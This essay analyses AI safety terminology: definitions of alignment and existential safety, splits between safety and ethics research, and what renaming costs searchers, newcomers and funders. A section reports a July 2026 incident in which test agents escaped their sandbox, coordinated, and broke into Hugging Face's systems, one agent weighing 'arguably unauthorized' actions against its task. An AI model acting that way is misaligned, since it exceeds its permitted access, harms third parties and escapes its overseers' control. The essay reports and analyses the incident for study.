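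A researcher could get an experiment accepted as catastrophic-risk work by adding a claim that the results will carry over to more powerful systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two papers could report similar experiments while only one includes the claim. The researchers who include it will be those who already believe catastrophic risk is important, so the label would select for that belief. I think this is the best argument against a catastrophic-risk label, and it would also apply to a new word.

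They also think companies can exploit a narrow word. A developer could talk about distant catastrophes and call that safety while resisting rules about the harm its products do now. Earlier worries about safetywashing were mostly about companies stretching a word's meaning, but here the company benefits from keeping it narrow.

The obvious worry is that catastrophic risks would get less attention in such a broad field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on these risks would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced harm more effectively than other work. They suspect that it is not more effective.

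Their comparison favours the broad definition partly because it assumes that, if everyone adopted it, the community would rank projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and would do this well. A real funder would have to compare a fairly measurable benefit, such as fewer job applicants wrongly rejected, with a small and disputed change in the probability of extinction. People who take extinction seriously may want a label so that they can fund and criticise each other's work without first having to show that it would prevent more harm than other projects. Such a label need not imply that other harms are unimportant, just as having cardiologists does not imply that cancer is unimportant. Even reviewers who judged every project on its merits would need words for the harm each one addresses.

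Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is still useful because it excludes much of the research on who may legitimately hold power, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on using AI to improve lives where there is no harm to prevent.

### The engineers' objection

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects more specifically to using alignment as a substitute for safety. In systems engineering, a requirement specifies what a system must do to satisfy the people it serves, and Khlaaf regards value alignment as one kind of requirement. Safety is separate because engineers look for harms that could occur even when the system meets its requirements perfectly.

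Her example is a self-driving car that is required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement derived from this would forbid the car from crossing a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that always reached the correct lane by forcing others to brake hard would meet the original requirement but be unsafe. Khlaaf concludes that people should not treat alignment even as a part of safety, and that confusing the two has let developers abdicate responsibility for safety by showing that a system does what they intended.

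This puts her closer to Krueger than their backgrounds would suggest. He added a note to his argument about terminology saying she had made a similar point. They disagree more about what to do next. Khlaaf wants developers to state the conditions under which a system is meant to operate and to assess hazards within them. She argues that without stated conditions, a general-purpose model has so many applications, and therefore so many risks, that nobody can assess its safety. Her method also covers how a system might escape the limits set for it, which is close to what worries catastrophic-risk researchers.

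A new word will repeat the mistake that she and Krueger both see in "alignment" if it implies that a system is safe because it serves its designer's intentions.

### How separate the research communities already are

Another narrow label might widen the existing split between AI safety and AI ethics research. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure that split in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches for relevance. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

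The 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, and the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, matched both lists.

Roytburg and Miller then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, and they report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. By my calculation, the figure would have been about 51% if the 1,233 pure-safety authors and 1,003 pure-ethics authors had chosen co-authors at random from the two groups combined. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the community labels at random.

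These figures overstate the split in some ways. More than half of the authors in the network (2,328) were mixed, meaning their papers matched both lists, so the 83.1% probably describes only the links between pure authors. Roytburg and Miller also call the connections between the communities fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one community to the other. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels, so most of this concentration seems to come from how AI researchers collaborate in general.

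The study also draws a different distinction from the one that matters for catastrophic-risk work. Roytburg and Miller built their safety keywords from surveys organised around *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which deals with practical failures. The study therefore shows a gap between ethics and a broad kind of safety research, much of which is not about extinction.

It also cannot show that words caused the gap. Roytburg and Miller blame separate conferences, funding and university departments. They recommend joint conference tracks in which technical and social scientists must write papers together. They also recommend shared tests, such as one that requires a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. Researchers could do this while keeping separate words for their work, but a new label tends to bring its own workshops and grants, which could deepen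 the split.

Better vocabulary would not remove the underlying disagreement either. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) think that a root difference between the alignment and ethics camps is how likely they consider out-of-control AI to be. People in the alignment camp generally expect that agents nobody can control will eventually be possible to build, while those in the ethics camp think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues stress that these are stereotypes and that many researchers fit neither, but they trace arguments about urgency, money and even good faith to this difference.

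### Six pieces of work under four definitions

One way to test a definition is to use it to sort real work. The table below sorts six kinds of work by what the work does rather than what the researchers hope for, so that similar experiments don't get different labels because their authors believe different things.

| Work | Intent alignment | Outcome alignment | Existential safety | All harm prevention |
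|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Yes | Depends on what people ask for | Depends on a forecast | No |
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Depends on whose intent counts | Depends on whether the model is "advanced" | Depends on the request and a forecast | Yes |
| Testing whether a model deceives its overseers | No | Yes | Depends on a forecast | Yes |
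| Containing agents so that they can do little damage | No | Yes | Depends on a forecast | Yes |
| A treaty to slow AI development until people can control it | No | Depends on whether a treaty is part of building AI | Yes | Yes |
| Removing bias from a hiring tool | Depends on what the employer wants | Depends on whether the tool is "advanced" | No | Yes |

Of the 24 cells, 14 have a clear answer and ten depend on something else.

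Intent alignment has two uncertain cells, and a writer can settle both by saying whose intent counts. If a chatbot refuses to tell a user how to make a nerve agent, it goes against the user's wishes but does what the developer wants. If the hiring tool has learned to mark women down, correcting it serves an employer who wants the best candidates, but for an employer who is happy with that pattern, the tool is already doing what it should. This fits Bristow and colleagues' complaint that it is euphemistic to call biased hiring decisions a "misalignment".

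Tests for deception fall under what Krueger calls assurance, not intent alignment, because they measure what a model is trying to do without changing it. Putting the tests and the training under one name would bring back the confusion between an aligned model and a model that someone has shown to be aligned. Some people will still find this separation too strict, since nobody could do the training well without the tests. Containment also falls outside intent alignment because it limits the damage an AI can do regardless of what the AI wants.

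Four of the cells for outcome alignment are uncertain because the term's first users left "advanced" and "good" undefined. A stricter definition could settle those cells. Instruction-following is the hardest case, because whether it leads to good outcomes depends on the instructions.

The uncertain cells for existential safety are different. Suppose researchers find that a current model conceals its mistakes from the people supervising it. If the same tests would expose a much more powerful model that was planning to take control, the work reduces existential risk. If the powerful model could recognise the tests and pass them, the work mainly improves a product and might make people overconfident. Containment raises the same question of whether methods carry over to more powerful models. For refusals, the answer depends on whether the request could lead to mass death and whether the model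 could give real help. A definition cannot settle these cases, because readers disagree about what future systems will be like.

The treaty clearly falls within the definition because its purpose is to reduce existential risk and the definition includes non-technical work. Someone who thinks AI poses no such risk would call the treaty pointless but would still recognise its purpose. Bias in a hiring tool clearly falls outside, although Critch and Krueger's point that fairness becomes a matter of survival at a large enough scale would make some similar cases harder to classify.

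The definition in the last column leaves no uncertain cells, but it groups the treaty with the hiring tool and everything else except instruction-following, whose main purpose is to make a model useful. Readers could apply it consistently and still not be able to pick out the catastrophic-risk work.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how these definitions overlap. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release drove most of the activity. OpenAI was running it with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure its abilities. The agents were looking for a way to pass a very difficult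 cybersecurity test, and agents meant to work separately began to share discoveries and divide up the work.

It was plainly a security failure. The agents exploited weaknesses at both companies and obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, whose staff had to handle it like any other intrusion into a commercial service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Some OpenAI staff had seen unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but those who led the response to an outage in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

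The attack on Hugging Face was also a temporary loss of control. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the agents as having escaped OpenAI's control. No person told them to attack anyone, and they continued for days before OpenAI noticed. Its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three outside investigators who spent a total of six days at OpenAI, also describes agents coordinating a hack over several days.

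It took longer to become clear whether this was a failure of intent alignment. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent and were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A reader could conclude that the models were trying to do what their designers wanted but went about it badly.

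Intent alignment allows for honest mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight after misreading a date. An agent that believed OpenAI had authorised it to enter Hugging Face's systems would have made such a mistake. But in reasoning that OpenAI published in August, one agent noted that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against the goal of solving the task. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped thinking about their own task and pursued things that might be useful to the group. These agents could fail the test of intent alignment without malice, by recognising what their designers wanted and putting something else first.

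OpenAI's account relies partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what caused their behaviour. So the assurance problem applies to the finding that the models were misaligned, as well as to claims that a model is aligned.

OpenAI's response included further alignment training, better isolation, closer monitoring and a delay to some of its training runs. Only the alignment training counts under a strict definition of intent alignment, so a grant programme limited to intent alignment would have excluded the other three measures, although they too might reduce the chance of something worse. A programme that used the broad definition of harm prevention would cover all four, along with ordinary work on securing Hugging Face's servers.

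The incident did not threaten humanity's survival. Readers who agree on every fact in the August reports could still disagree about whether it belongs in the literature on existential safety, because they may expect different things of later systems. OpenAI says that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. Readers who expect later systems to be both more capable and harder to stop will see an early, small example of how people could lose control permanently, while others will see a serious breach by software that a company had failed to isolate properly.

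### Which separations hold

Four of the separations do not depend on any forecast, so people who think extinction is very unlikely can accept them. What a system is trying to do differs from what it is able to do, even if researchers struggle to measure the difference. A model that seems aligned differs from one that somebody has shown to be aligned. A technique for controlling a model's behaviour differs from a company's decision about how the model should behave. Intent alignment differs from existential safety, because a treaty or a secure container could reduce the risk of extinction without changing any AI's intentions.

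The separation between catastrophic-risk work and product safety is weaker. It can distinguish a treaty from a hiring tool, but most technical research on current models lies in between, and its classification depends on whether the results will carry over to more powerful systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's complaint about selecting for belief also applies here.

Even a definition that seems neutral can include a forecast of which problems will be urgent. One reason Christiano originally gave for his narrow definition was that it left out problems he considered much less urgent. Wei Dai objected that some of the excluded problems were urgent too. For example, an AI that sincerely wanted to help people might still corrupt their values with wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments. Dai felt that merely using the term in Christiano's sense implied agreement with his priorities. Christiano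 accepted part of this, writing that it is bad to use a definition to "implicitly prioritize or deprioritize research", and that he should not have given urgency as a reason. He still wanted to discuss the problems separately.

For research that falls between product safety and existential safety, it would help if researchers said which assumption connects their results to catastrophe. A paper on deception in current models might say that its results matter for existential safety only if more capable models deceive people in similar ways. A reader who doubts that they will could still use the paper as product-safety research without arguing about whether it used the right name.

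## What a change of name costs literature searches, newcomers and funders

A new name mainly helps the people who know it. Everyone else has to discover it, work out what it covers, and remember the old names to find older work. Researchers have measured some of these problems, though mostly in health research and cave science rather than AI. People have argued that the others exist but haven't measured them. An old word that nobody has defined causes several of the same problems.

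### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of relevant papers that a search finds, and precision is the share of its results that are relevant. Improving one usually worsens the other. Someone looking for work on catastrophic risk could search for "AI" and miss very little, but would have to sort through a huge number of irrelevant papers. A search for "notkilleveryoneism" would return mostly relevant results but miss almost all the relevant papers.

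Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 relevant papers exist. Of these, 400 contain "AI safety", 350 contain "alignment", 150 contain a newer and narrower label, and 100 contain none of the three. A search for "AI safety" returns 4,000 records, because people also use the phrase for product safety. Adding "alignment" to the search brings in another 5,000, some of them about aligning DNA sequences. Adding the narrow label brings in only 200 more.

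| Labels searched | Records found | Relevant papers found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI safety" | 4,000 | 400 | 40% | 10% |
| "AI safety" and "alignment" | 9,000 | 750 | 75% | 8.3% |
| Both, and the narrow label | 9,200 | 900 | 90% | 9.8% |

At one abstract a minute, reading everything under the two older labels would take 150 hours, and reading everything under the narrow one would take a little over three. The narrow label would yield 150 relevant papers, which is a lot for the time spent.

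But only a person who already knows the narrow label can run that search. Someone who knows just the two older labels finds 75% of the literature. If the 150 authors had stayed with "alignment", the same person would have found 900 papers, so the change of name lowered that person's recall by 15 percentage points. Three-quarters of the results are relevant for someone who knows only the narrow label, but they find 15% of the literature and may not realise that the rest exists.

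Authors can avoid most of this loss by putting the old term beside the new one in the abstract, as MIRI did when it wrote "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)". Someone searching for the old labels would then find all 900 papers, and those who know the narrow label could still search by it.

The last 100 papers contain none of the labels, so searching for the labels won't find them. Reviewers find such papers by citation tracing, also called snowballing. They start from a few papers they know, read the reference lists, and look up later papers that cite the starting papers. This works if researchers cite work that uses different terms from their own, but a group with its own words, conferences and reading lists may never cite any of the starting papers.

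### Two people seldom choose the same word

The best-known study of this problem is *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987), which examined the words people spontaneously chose for things in five areas related to computer applications. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. In simulations where a system recognised only one word for each thing, 80–90% of attempts to reach the thing failed in many common situations.

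Furnas and colleagues thought that choosing a better word would achieve little. In the opening of their article, which the blogger Patrick Durusau reproduces, they write that no single word, "however well chosen", covers more than a small proportion of people's attempts. They recommended giving each thing many names, and in their tests, long lists of aliases raised success rates three- to fivefold.

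The figure of 0.20 is probably too pessimistic for researchers, who learn a common vocabulary by reading the same papers. It applies better to outsiders, such as journalists or civil servants who search for "rogue AI" or "AI takeover". "Existential safety" is one more phrase they would be unlikely to guess. Furnas and colleagues found that designers nearly always underestimated the problem, and people who name a research field may well do the same, since the name seems obvious to them.

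### One field with a hundred names

The study of how to get health research findings into medical practice grew up without an agreed name. Canadians call it "knowledge translation", and other names include "know-do gap" in Australia and "research utilization" among American nurses. These names came from different countries and disciplines, whereas people in AI safety have often replaced names on purpose. The effect on someone searching the literature is much the same, because relevant work is spread across several names.

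McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2010), in *A cross-sectional study of the number and frequency of terms*, set out to build search filters that would retrieve every article on knowledge translation and no others. To do so, they needed to know which articles were on the subject, whatever terms the articles used. They took all 2,603 original and review articles that 12 health journals published in 2006. Two of the researchers classified each article independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that 581 articles (22%) were about knowledge translation.

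Separately, the team collected 100 terms that meant the same as "knowledge translation" or something close to it, and searched for them in the titles and abstracts of the 2,594 articles indexed in the medical database Medline. Only 46 of the terms appeared at all, and just 11 appeared ten or more times in the relevant articles. Neither "knowledge translation" nor "implementation science" appeared.

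The published percentages also make it possible to work out how well some individual words would have served a searcher.

| Search term | Articles found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use" and its variants | 1,000 | 31% | 18% |
| "Change" and its variants | 359 | 16% | 25% |
| "Implementation" | 63 | 5% | 49% |
| "Implementation" close to "research" | 4 | 0.7% | 100% |

A search for "use" did slightly worse than picking articles at random, since 22% of all the articles were relevant. A search for "implementation" near "research" found four articles, all relevant, but missed more than 99% of the relevant articles.

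This is the strongest evidence about the drawbacks of having many names, because McKibbon and colleagues decided which articles were relevant by reading them. They looked for the standard terms only in titles and abstracts, so some articles may have used them in the body. Their sample covered 12 journals from a single year, and writing habits may have changed since.

The names in such a field also keep changing. *Towards a common terminology*, a later attempt to simplify the vocabulary, cites Walshe's analysis of more than 20,000 publications on improving the quality of health care. Walshe found that authors had used many terms for an essentially similar set of approaches, and that each term rose and fell in popularity over time. A searcher who knew only the current term would find recent work and miss earlier work on the same idea.

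Fields can reverse this if enough people cooperate. McKibbon and colleagues give the example of drowning. Clinicians and researchers met under the World Health Organization and agreed on one definition, now used internationally. AI safety has no comparable body, and agreeing on a definition of "alignment" would be harder.

### How reviews of AI safety have searched

A review's search string, the list of words its authors type into a database, shows which names they thought the field went by. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives its search string in full. The search covered titles, abstracts and author keywords in Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work. A paper had to mention AI or machine learning in some form and contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It also had to contain a word connected with some stage of an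 AI system's life, but that list included "system", "model" and "data", which nearly all AI papers contain.

This search produced 2,666 papers after the reviewers removed duplicates, and tracing citations from 11 influential papers added 117. The reviewers screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383 of the 2,783 papers, or about 14%. That figure is only a rough guide to precision, because they also rejected relevant papers that were too specific to a single application.

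Their search string has no word for extinction, catastrophe or loss of control, so it would have missed a paper on "existential risk from AI" if the title, abstract and keywords contained no word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It can miss recent papers too. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents that attack the systems they run on, and ways to prevent "unaligned AI actions" such as copying data out without authorisation. Many people would call that catastrophic-risk work, but the title and abstract contain no word beginning with any of the three stems. The political shift from "safety" to "security" has therefore already made some work harder to find under the old names.

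Where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched also affected what they found. They left out most preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and all discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. They acknowledge that these forums are central platforms for some communities and that AI safety research often first appears on preprint sites. They ran their search on 1 November 2023, so it missed all later work.

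These choices affect their conclusion about what "AI safety" means. They argue that people should not equate it with existential risk, because the research covers many practical problems. The largest group of papers in their collection dealt with problems caused by noise and outliers, for example a classifier that fails on mislabelled data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and their examples include corrigibility and an agent that can modify its own code.

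"Robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data, so a search for it will bring in many papers about noise. Leaving out the forums removes much of the writing about extinction. The collection is good evidence that many researchers who publish peer-reviewed work pursue safety in the practical sense, since only papers that stated a need for safe AI were included. It gives little indication of how large the catastrophic-risk literature is by comparison.

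Other reviews have different gaps.

| Review | Search method | Work that the method tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Three word stems in two databases, with citation tracing | Forum posts, most preprints, and papers that use other words |
| Roytburg and Miller | 216 keywords applied to the papers of 12 conferences, then a language model | Journals, preprints, forum posts, and papers that match no keyword |
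| Chen and colleagues | "Predefined keyword combinations", with citation tracing | Unknown without the keywords |
| *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction* | Only work that explicitly connects AI with safety cases | Similar arguments that their authors call something else |

Roytburg and Miller, who measured the split between safety and ethics research, searched with far more keywords than Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh. Their language model could filter out irrelevant papers but could not recover relevant ones that the keywords had missed, because they gave it only papers that matched at least one keyword. They excluded preprints partly to avoid counting the same work twice, since many authors post a paper online and then publish it at a conference.

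*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) describes its literature search without listing the keywords. Readers can't tell whether the search included "existential safety", or whether "alignment" returned more papers about models' manners than about their hidden aims. When a field has several overlapping names, readers need a review's search terms to check what it covers.

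The last review in the table, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), shows a narrow label working fairly well. It includes closely related kinds of structured argument and excludes general work on AI ethics and governance with no clear connection to safety cases. Unlike a newly coined term, "safety case" was established in engineering before AI researchers adopted it and has a stable definition, so two reviewers can probably agree on whether most papers belong.

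None of these reviews measured its own recall. That would take a study like the one on knowledge translation. Researchers would read every paper in a set of venues, decide which ones are about catastrophic risk, and then check what words the titles and abstracts contain. Until someone does this for AI, we won't know how much changing names reduces recall.

### What unfamiliar words do to newcomers

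Finding the right material can be tedious for a newcomer. *How Do Clinicians Learn About Knowledge Translation?* reports a search for online courses in which the researchers had to enter nine different terms for the field, one at a time. A student looking for a course on preventing AI catastrophe would have to do something similar with "AI safety", "alignment", "existential safety" and now "AI security", and might not know to try all four.

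Experiments on jargon have measured the other difficulty. *Don't dumb it down* (Shulman and Bullock, 2020) recruited 393 Americans online in the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each person read about COVID-19, flood risk or federal policy on national emergencies. Half read a version with 20 technical terms, and the others read a version with simpler words in their place. Everyone then rated how easy the text was to read on a scale from 1 to 7.

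The technical terms lowered the rating by 0.74 points for emergency policy and by 0.47 for floods. Readers who found the text harder also resisted its message more and considered it less credible. The technical terms had no detectable effect for COVID-19, which Shulman and Bullock attributed to people tolerating difficult words when they badly want information. The evidence for that explanation is mixed, because the effect for COVID-19 differed clearly from the effect for emergency policy, but its difference from the effect for floods could be due to chance.

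If motivation matters, people who already consider AI an emergency will tolerate an unfamiliar name, but people who have not yet thought about it will find it off-putting. This is a problem for a field that wants to recruit, because its members are poor judges of how the name sounds to outsiders.

Defining the word may not solve the problem. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports an experiment with 650 people in which jargon made scientific information harder to process even when the text defined it. Readers of the jargon also identified less with the science community, which in turn affected how interested they said they were and how well they thought they understood. Shulman said in Ohio State News' *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* that too many people think defining their terms settles everything.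 She considered jargon appropriate for scientific audiences, so a definition could still work well in a research paper or a grant call.

*Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) also reports an experiment with 650 people, possibly the same ones, since the two groups of researchers overlap. Jargon made people resist persuasion more, see more risk in new technologies and support their adoption less. But an obscure name would not necessarily help campaigners against dangerous AI by making AI seem riskier. In the pandemic experiment, where the texts were warnings, harder wording tended to make readers perceive less risk. In both experiments, harder wording weakened the text's message.

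Jargon can also make a text seem more credible. Shulman and Bullock found this effect once they controlled for how easy readers had found the text. Rogers and Shulman (2025), in *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading*, describe nine experiments by Cruz and Lombrozo with nearly 6,700 participants. Participants read either complete explanations of scientific phenomena or circular ones, which assume what they are meant to explain, written in plain language or with jargon. The jargon affected how people perceived an explanation differently from how well they understood it. A technical-sounding name for AI safety research might therefore impress people without informing them.

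Newcomers who don't understand a word may also avoid asking about it. *Jargon in the Workplace Reduces Processing Fluency* (2025) describes an experiment in which workplace jargon lowered people's confidence in their own abilities and their intention to seek and share information. The experiment measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do in a real job. Still, it suggests that new staff at a laboratory or institute with its own vocabulary will ask fewer questions than they should.

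All of these experiments used passages of text, and none tested the name of a research field. One unfamiliar phrase in a job advertisement is much easier to handle than 20 technical terms on a page. A narrow name can also use plain words, as Critch's "large scale risk" does, and "notkilleveryoneism" needs no definition. Evidence from people entering AI safety is anecdotal, and much of it, like the complaint that the goal of alignment is hazy, concerns the old terms.

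### Specialised words and citations

A new name could also reduce how often other researchers cite the work. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, studied research on caves, which involves many disciplines and a lot of disputed vocabulary. Their deposited material, *Specialized terminology limits the citability of scientific papers*, covers 21,486 articles. They found that articles with a higher proportion of jargon in their titles and abstracts had received significantly fewer citations.

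The New York Times' *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* (2021) adds that no paper with more than 450 citations had jargon in its title. In nearly all of those papers, jargon made up less than 1% of the abstract. At that rate, a 200-word abstract could contain only one specialised term, so naming the field would leave no room for another.

Jargon may not be the cause of this correlation. A paper about a single species of cave beetle will contain more specialised words than a paper about how caves form, and fewer people will cite it however well it is written. Martínez and Mammola still advise researchers to keep jargon out of titles and abstracts where they can.

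That advice is hard to follow for anyone promoting a new label. Databases search titles and abstracts, so a label that appears only in the body of a paper doesn't help searches find it. Authors therefore have to put the label where Martínez and Mammola think specialised words do the most harm. The harm is probably small for a phrase made of familiar words, such as "existential safety", and larger for an invented term.

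*Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) measured jargon across hundreds of subfields. Jargon was associated with more citations in some subfields and fewer in others, but with less influence on other disciplines in almost all of them. If the same holds for catastrophic-risk work, a special name might do no harm among specialists while making it harder to reach the security engineers, lawyers and political scientists whose help the field needs.

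### What funders have to work out

Funders use a field's name to announce what they will fund and to judge how much others already spend on it, and a change of name can disrupt both.

A foundation that counts search results to judge whether catastrophic-risk work is short of money could be misled by either name. In the illustration above, where 1,000 papers are relevant, a search for "AI safety" returns 4,000 records, and the foundation might conclude that the field is crowded. A search for the narrow label returns 200, and the foundation might think that hardly anyone works on the problem. Advocates of a new name have an incentive to quote the smaller count, which makes their cause look neglected.

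Health research shows that funders can share a term without agreeing on what it covers. *Engaging With a Wiki Related to Knowledge Translation* notes that health funding agencies differ in how they define knowledge translation in practice. An applicant could therefore submit the same project description to two agencies and fall within the scope of only one. According to *Situating the KTA gap in clinical research*, a group led by Ian Graham had counted 29 terms like "knowledge translation" in a review that paid special attention to how granting agencies use them.

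Researchers also may not adopt the term a funder prefers. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research had its own formal definition of "knowledge translation", yet McKibbon and colleagues found the phrase in none of the titles or abstracts they searched. Most of the 12 journals were not Canadian, so the phrase may have been more common elsewhere. But a funder that expects its money to spread a new name should check that researchers are using it.

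The names of AI funders and their programmes cause the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a funding programme called the Alignment Project. Applicants can't tell from the title whether it would pay for work on containing agents, which counts as alignment under some of the field's definitions but not others, so they need a statement of scope. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of catastrophic-risk work, now operates as Coefficient Giving, so anyone tracing its past grants has to know both names.

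The rules reviewers use to sort papers are a useful guide to writing such a statement. The review of safety cases specifies what it includes and what it leaves out, and a reader can apply the rule to a document without knowing anything about its author. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh rejected papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. That rule is easy to apply, but an author can satisfy it by adding a sentence to the introduction.

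A funding call with a similar rule would encourage applicants to add the sentence, and relabelling for gain (a form of capture) would begin that way. The closest documented case is the forecasting paper with the far-fetched X-Risk Sheet, though no grant depended on that form. It is plausible that applicants relabel projects to suit AI safety calls, but this is inferred from their incentives. A funder could test it by comparing successful applications with what the same researchers called their work a year earlier.

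Some people who work on AI security think terminology deserves funding. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and other organisations about priorities for the field, and the resulting agenda includes "harmonized terminology". It was not among the ten areas that participants rated most important, which include a national deterrence strategy and systems for sharing incident reports. That ranking seems fair, because confusion over names slows other work, but few people would put fixing it ahead of the work itself.

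### Costs that the old words already impose

These drawbacks need to be weighed against those of keeping a word that nobody has defined. Lucy and colleagues looked for two kinds of barrier: rare specialised terms that outsiders don't know, and common words that outsiders misunderstand because they have different meanings in different fields. A newly coined name creates the first kind of barrier, and "alignment" and "safety" are examples of the second.

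Misunderstandings are harder for readers to notice when a name uses familiar words. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment in which people without medical training read arguments about medical questions, written either with many technical terms or with familiar words in their place. The questions were equally complex, but readers of the easy version agreed with the claims more, felt more confident in their own judgement and had less desire to consult an expert. Newcomers may look up "existential safety", but they will probably assume that "AI safety" means what it seems to mean.

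Bristow and colleagues argue that using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that a biased police system is not a safety matter for the people it harms. They also argue that "alignment" hides a series of choices by suggesting that someone has lined up two well-defined things. An AI might follow what people say they want, what their behaviour shows they want or what would be good for them, and these can differ. It also has to be aligned with somebody in particular or with a group whose members disagree. A narrower name for catastrophic-risk work would remove some of the confusion about "safety", but people who kept using "alignment" would still have to make these choices.

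| Cost | Evidence for it | Whether an undefined old word imposes it too |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers miss papers under another name | Measured in health research and in tests of word choice, but not in AI safety | Less often, if everyone keeps the old word |
| Searchers read many irrelevant papers | A review of AI safety discarded about 86% of its records | Yes, and a narrow word reduces it |
| Lay readers lose interest | Measured with passages full of jargon, never with one name | Seldom, but they may wrongly think they understand |
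| Other researchers cite the work less | A correlation in cave research, with mixed results elsewhere | Probably not |
| Funders misjudge the size or scope of a field | Argued, with some support from health research | Yes |

Each person has to learn a new label only once, but in the illustration, anyone who searches for the two older labels has to discard 8,250 irrelevant records every time they search. Over enough searches, a narrow label that lasts would save more work than it takes to learn.

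That calculation depends on the label lasting. If the field replaces its name every five years, someone looking for 20 years of work needs at least four labels and has to know the order they appeared in. Each new one lengthens the list, because older papers keep their original labels.

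## How to choose between a new word, a qualifier and a stated definition

People in the field have proposed five options for a group unhappy with "alignment" or "safety". It can coin a new word, add a qualifier to the old one, define the old one at first use, do without an umbrella word, or help build a shared taxonomy. The options differ most in how many other people have to cooperate. An author can define a term without anyone else's help, but a new word does little until readers learn it, and a taxonomy needs several research communities to agree.

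### Coining a new word

In 2017 a contributor to an online forum proposed that people worried about superintelligence should talk about "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". The contributor thought that "AI risk" made listeners picture a hostile superintelligence and dismiss the subject as science fiction, whereas an accident involves no malice. The contributor took the definition of an accident from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes it as unintended, harmful behaviour that results from poor design. This covered the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, a household robot that cooks the cat when its owner asks for dinner, and a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal.

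On this scale, sceptics and worriers would disagree only about how large an accident could get, and both could support research on the smaller ones. The contributor also thought the wording would help in government, where an official who brings up extinction may face ridicule, because a discussion of accidents of every size would already include the largest.

One commenter asked whether "AI accidents" would pick up the same baggage as "AI risk" through the euphemism treadmill. The contributor thought this was possible but not a reason to give up a better framing. Other commenters worried more about what the term would cover. One said roboticists could claim the label, since most robotics research tries to stop machines from crashing into things, and recalled that chemists had relabelled their work as nanotechnology when that field had money. Another objected that an accident happens when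 a system departs from how it normally works, while the feared catastrophe could come from a powerful system doing exactly what its specification says.

The breadth was deliberate, though. The new wording would have made extinction easier to raise in a meeting, but it would also have made it harder to tell which research was about extinction.

"Accidents" has survived as the name of a risk category. Open Philanthropy was already using "accident risk" for scenarios that don't involve misuse, and the 2023 advice to governments about which alignment work to support pairs the same two words. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on AGI, cites an essay called "Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure". No institute or major funding programme appears to have adopted "AI accidents" as the field's name.

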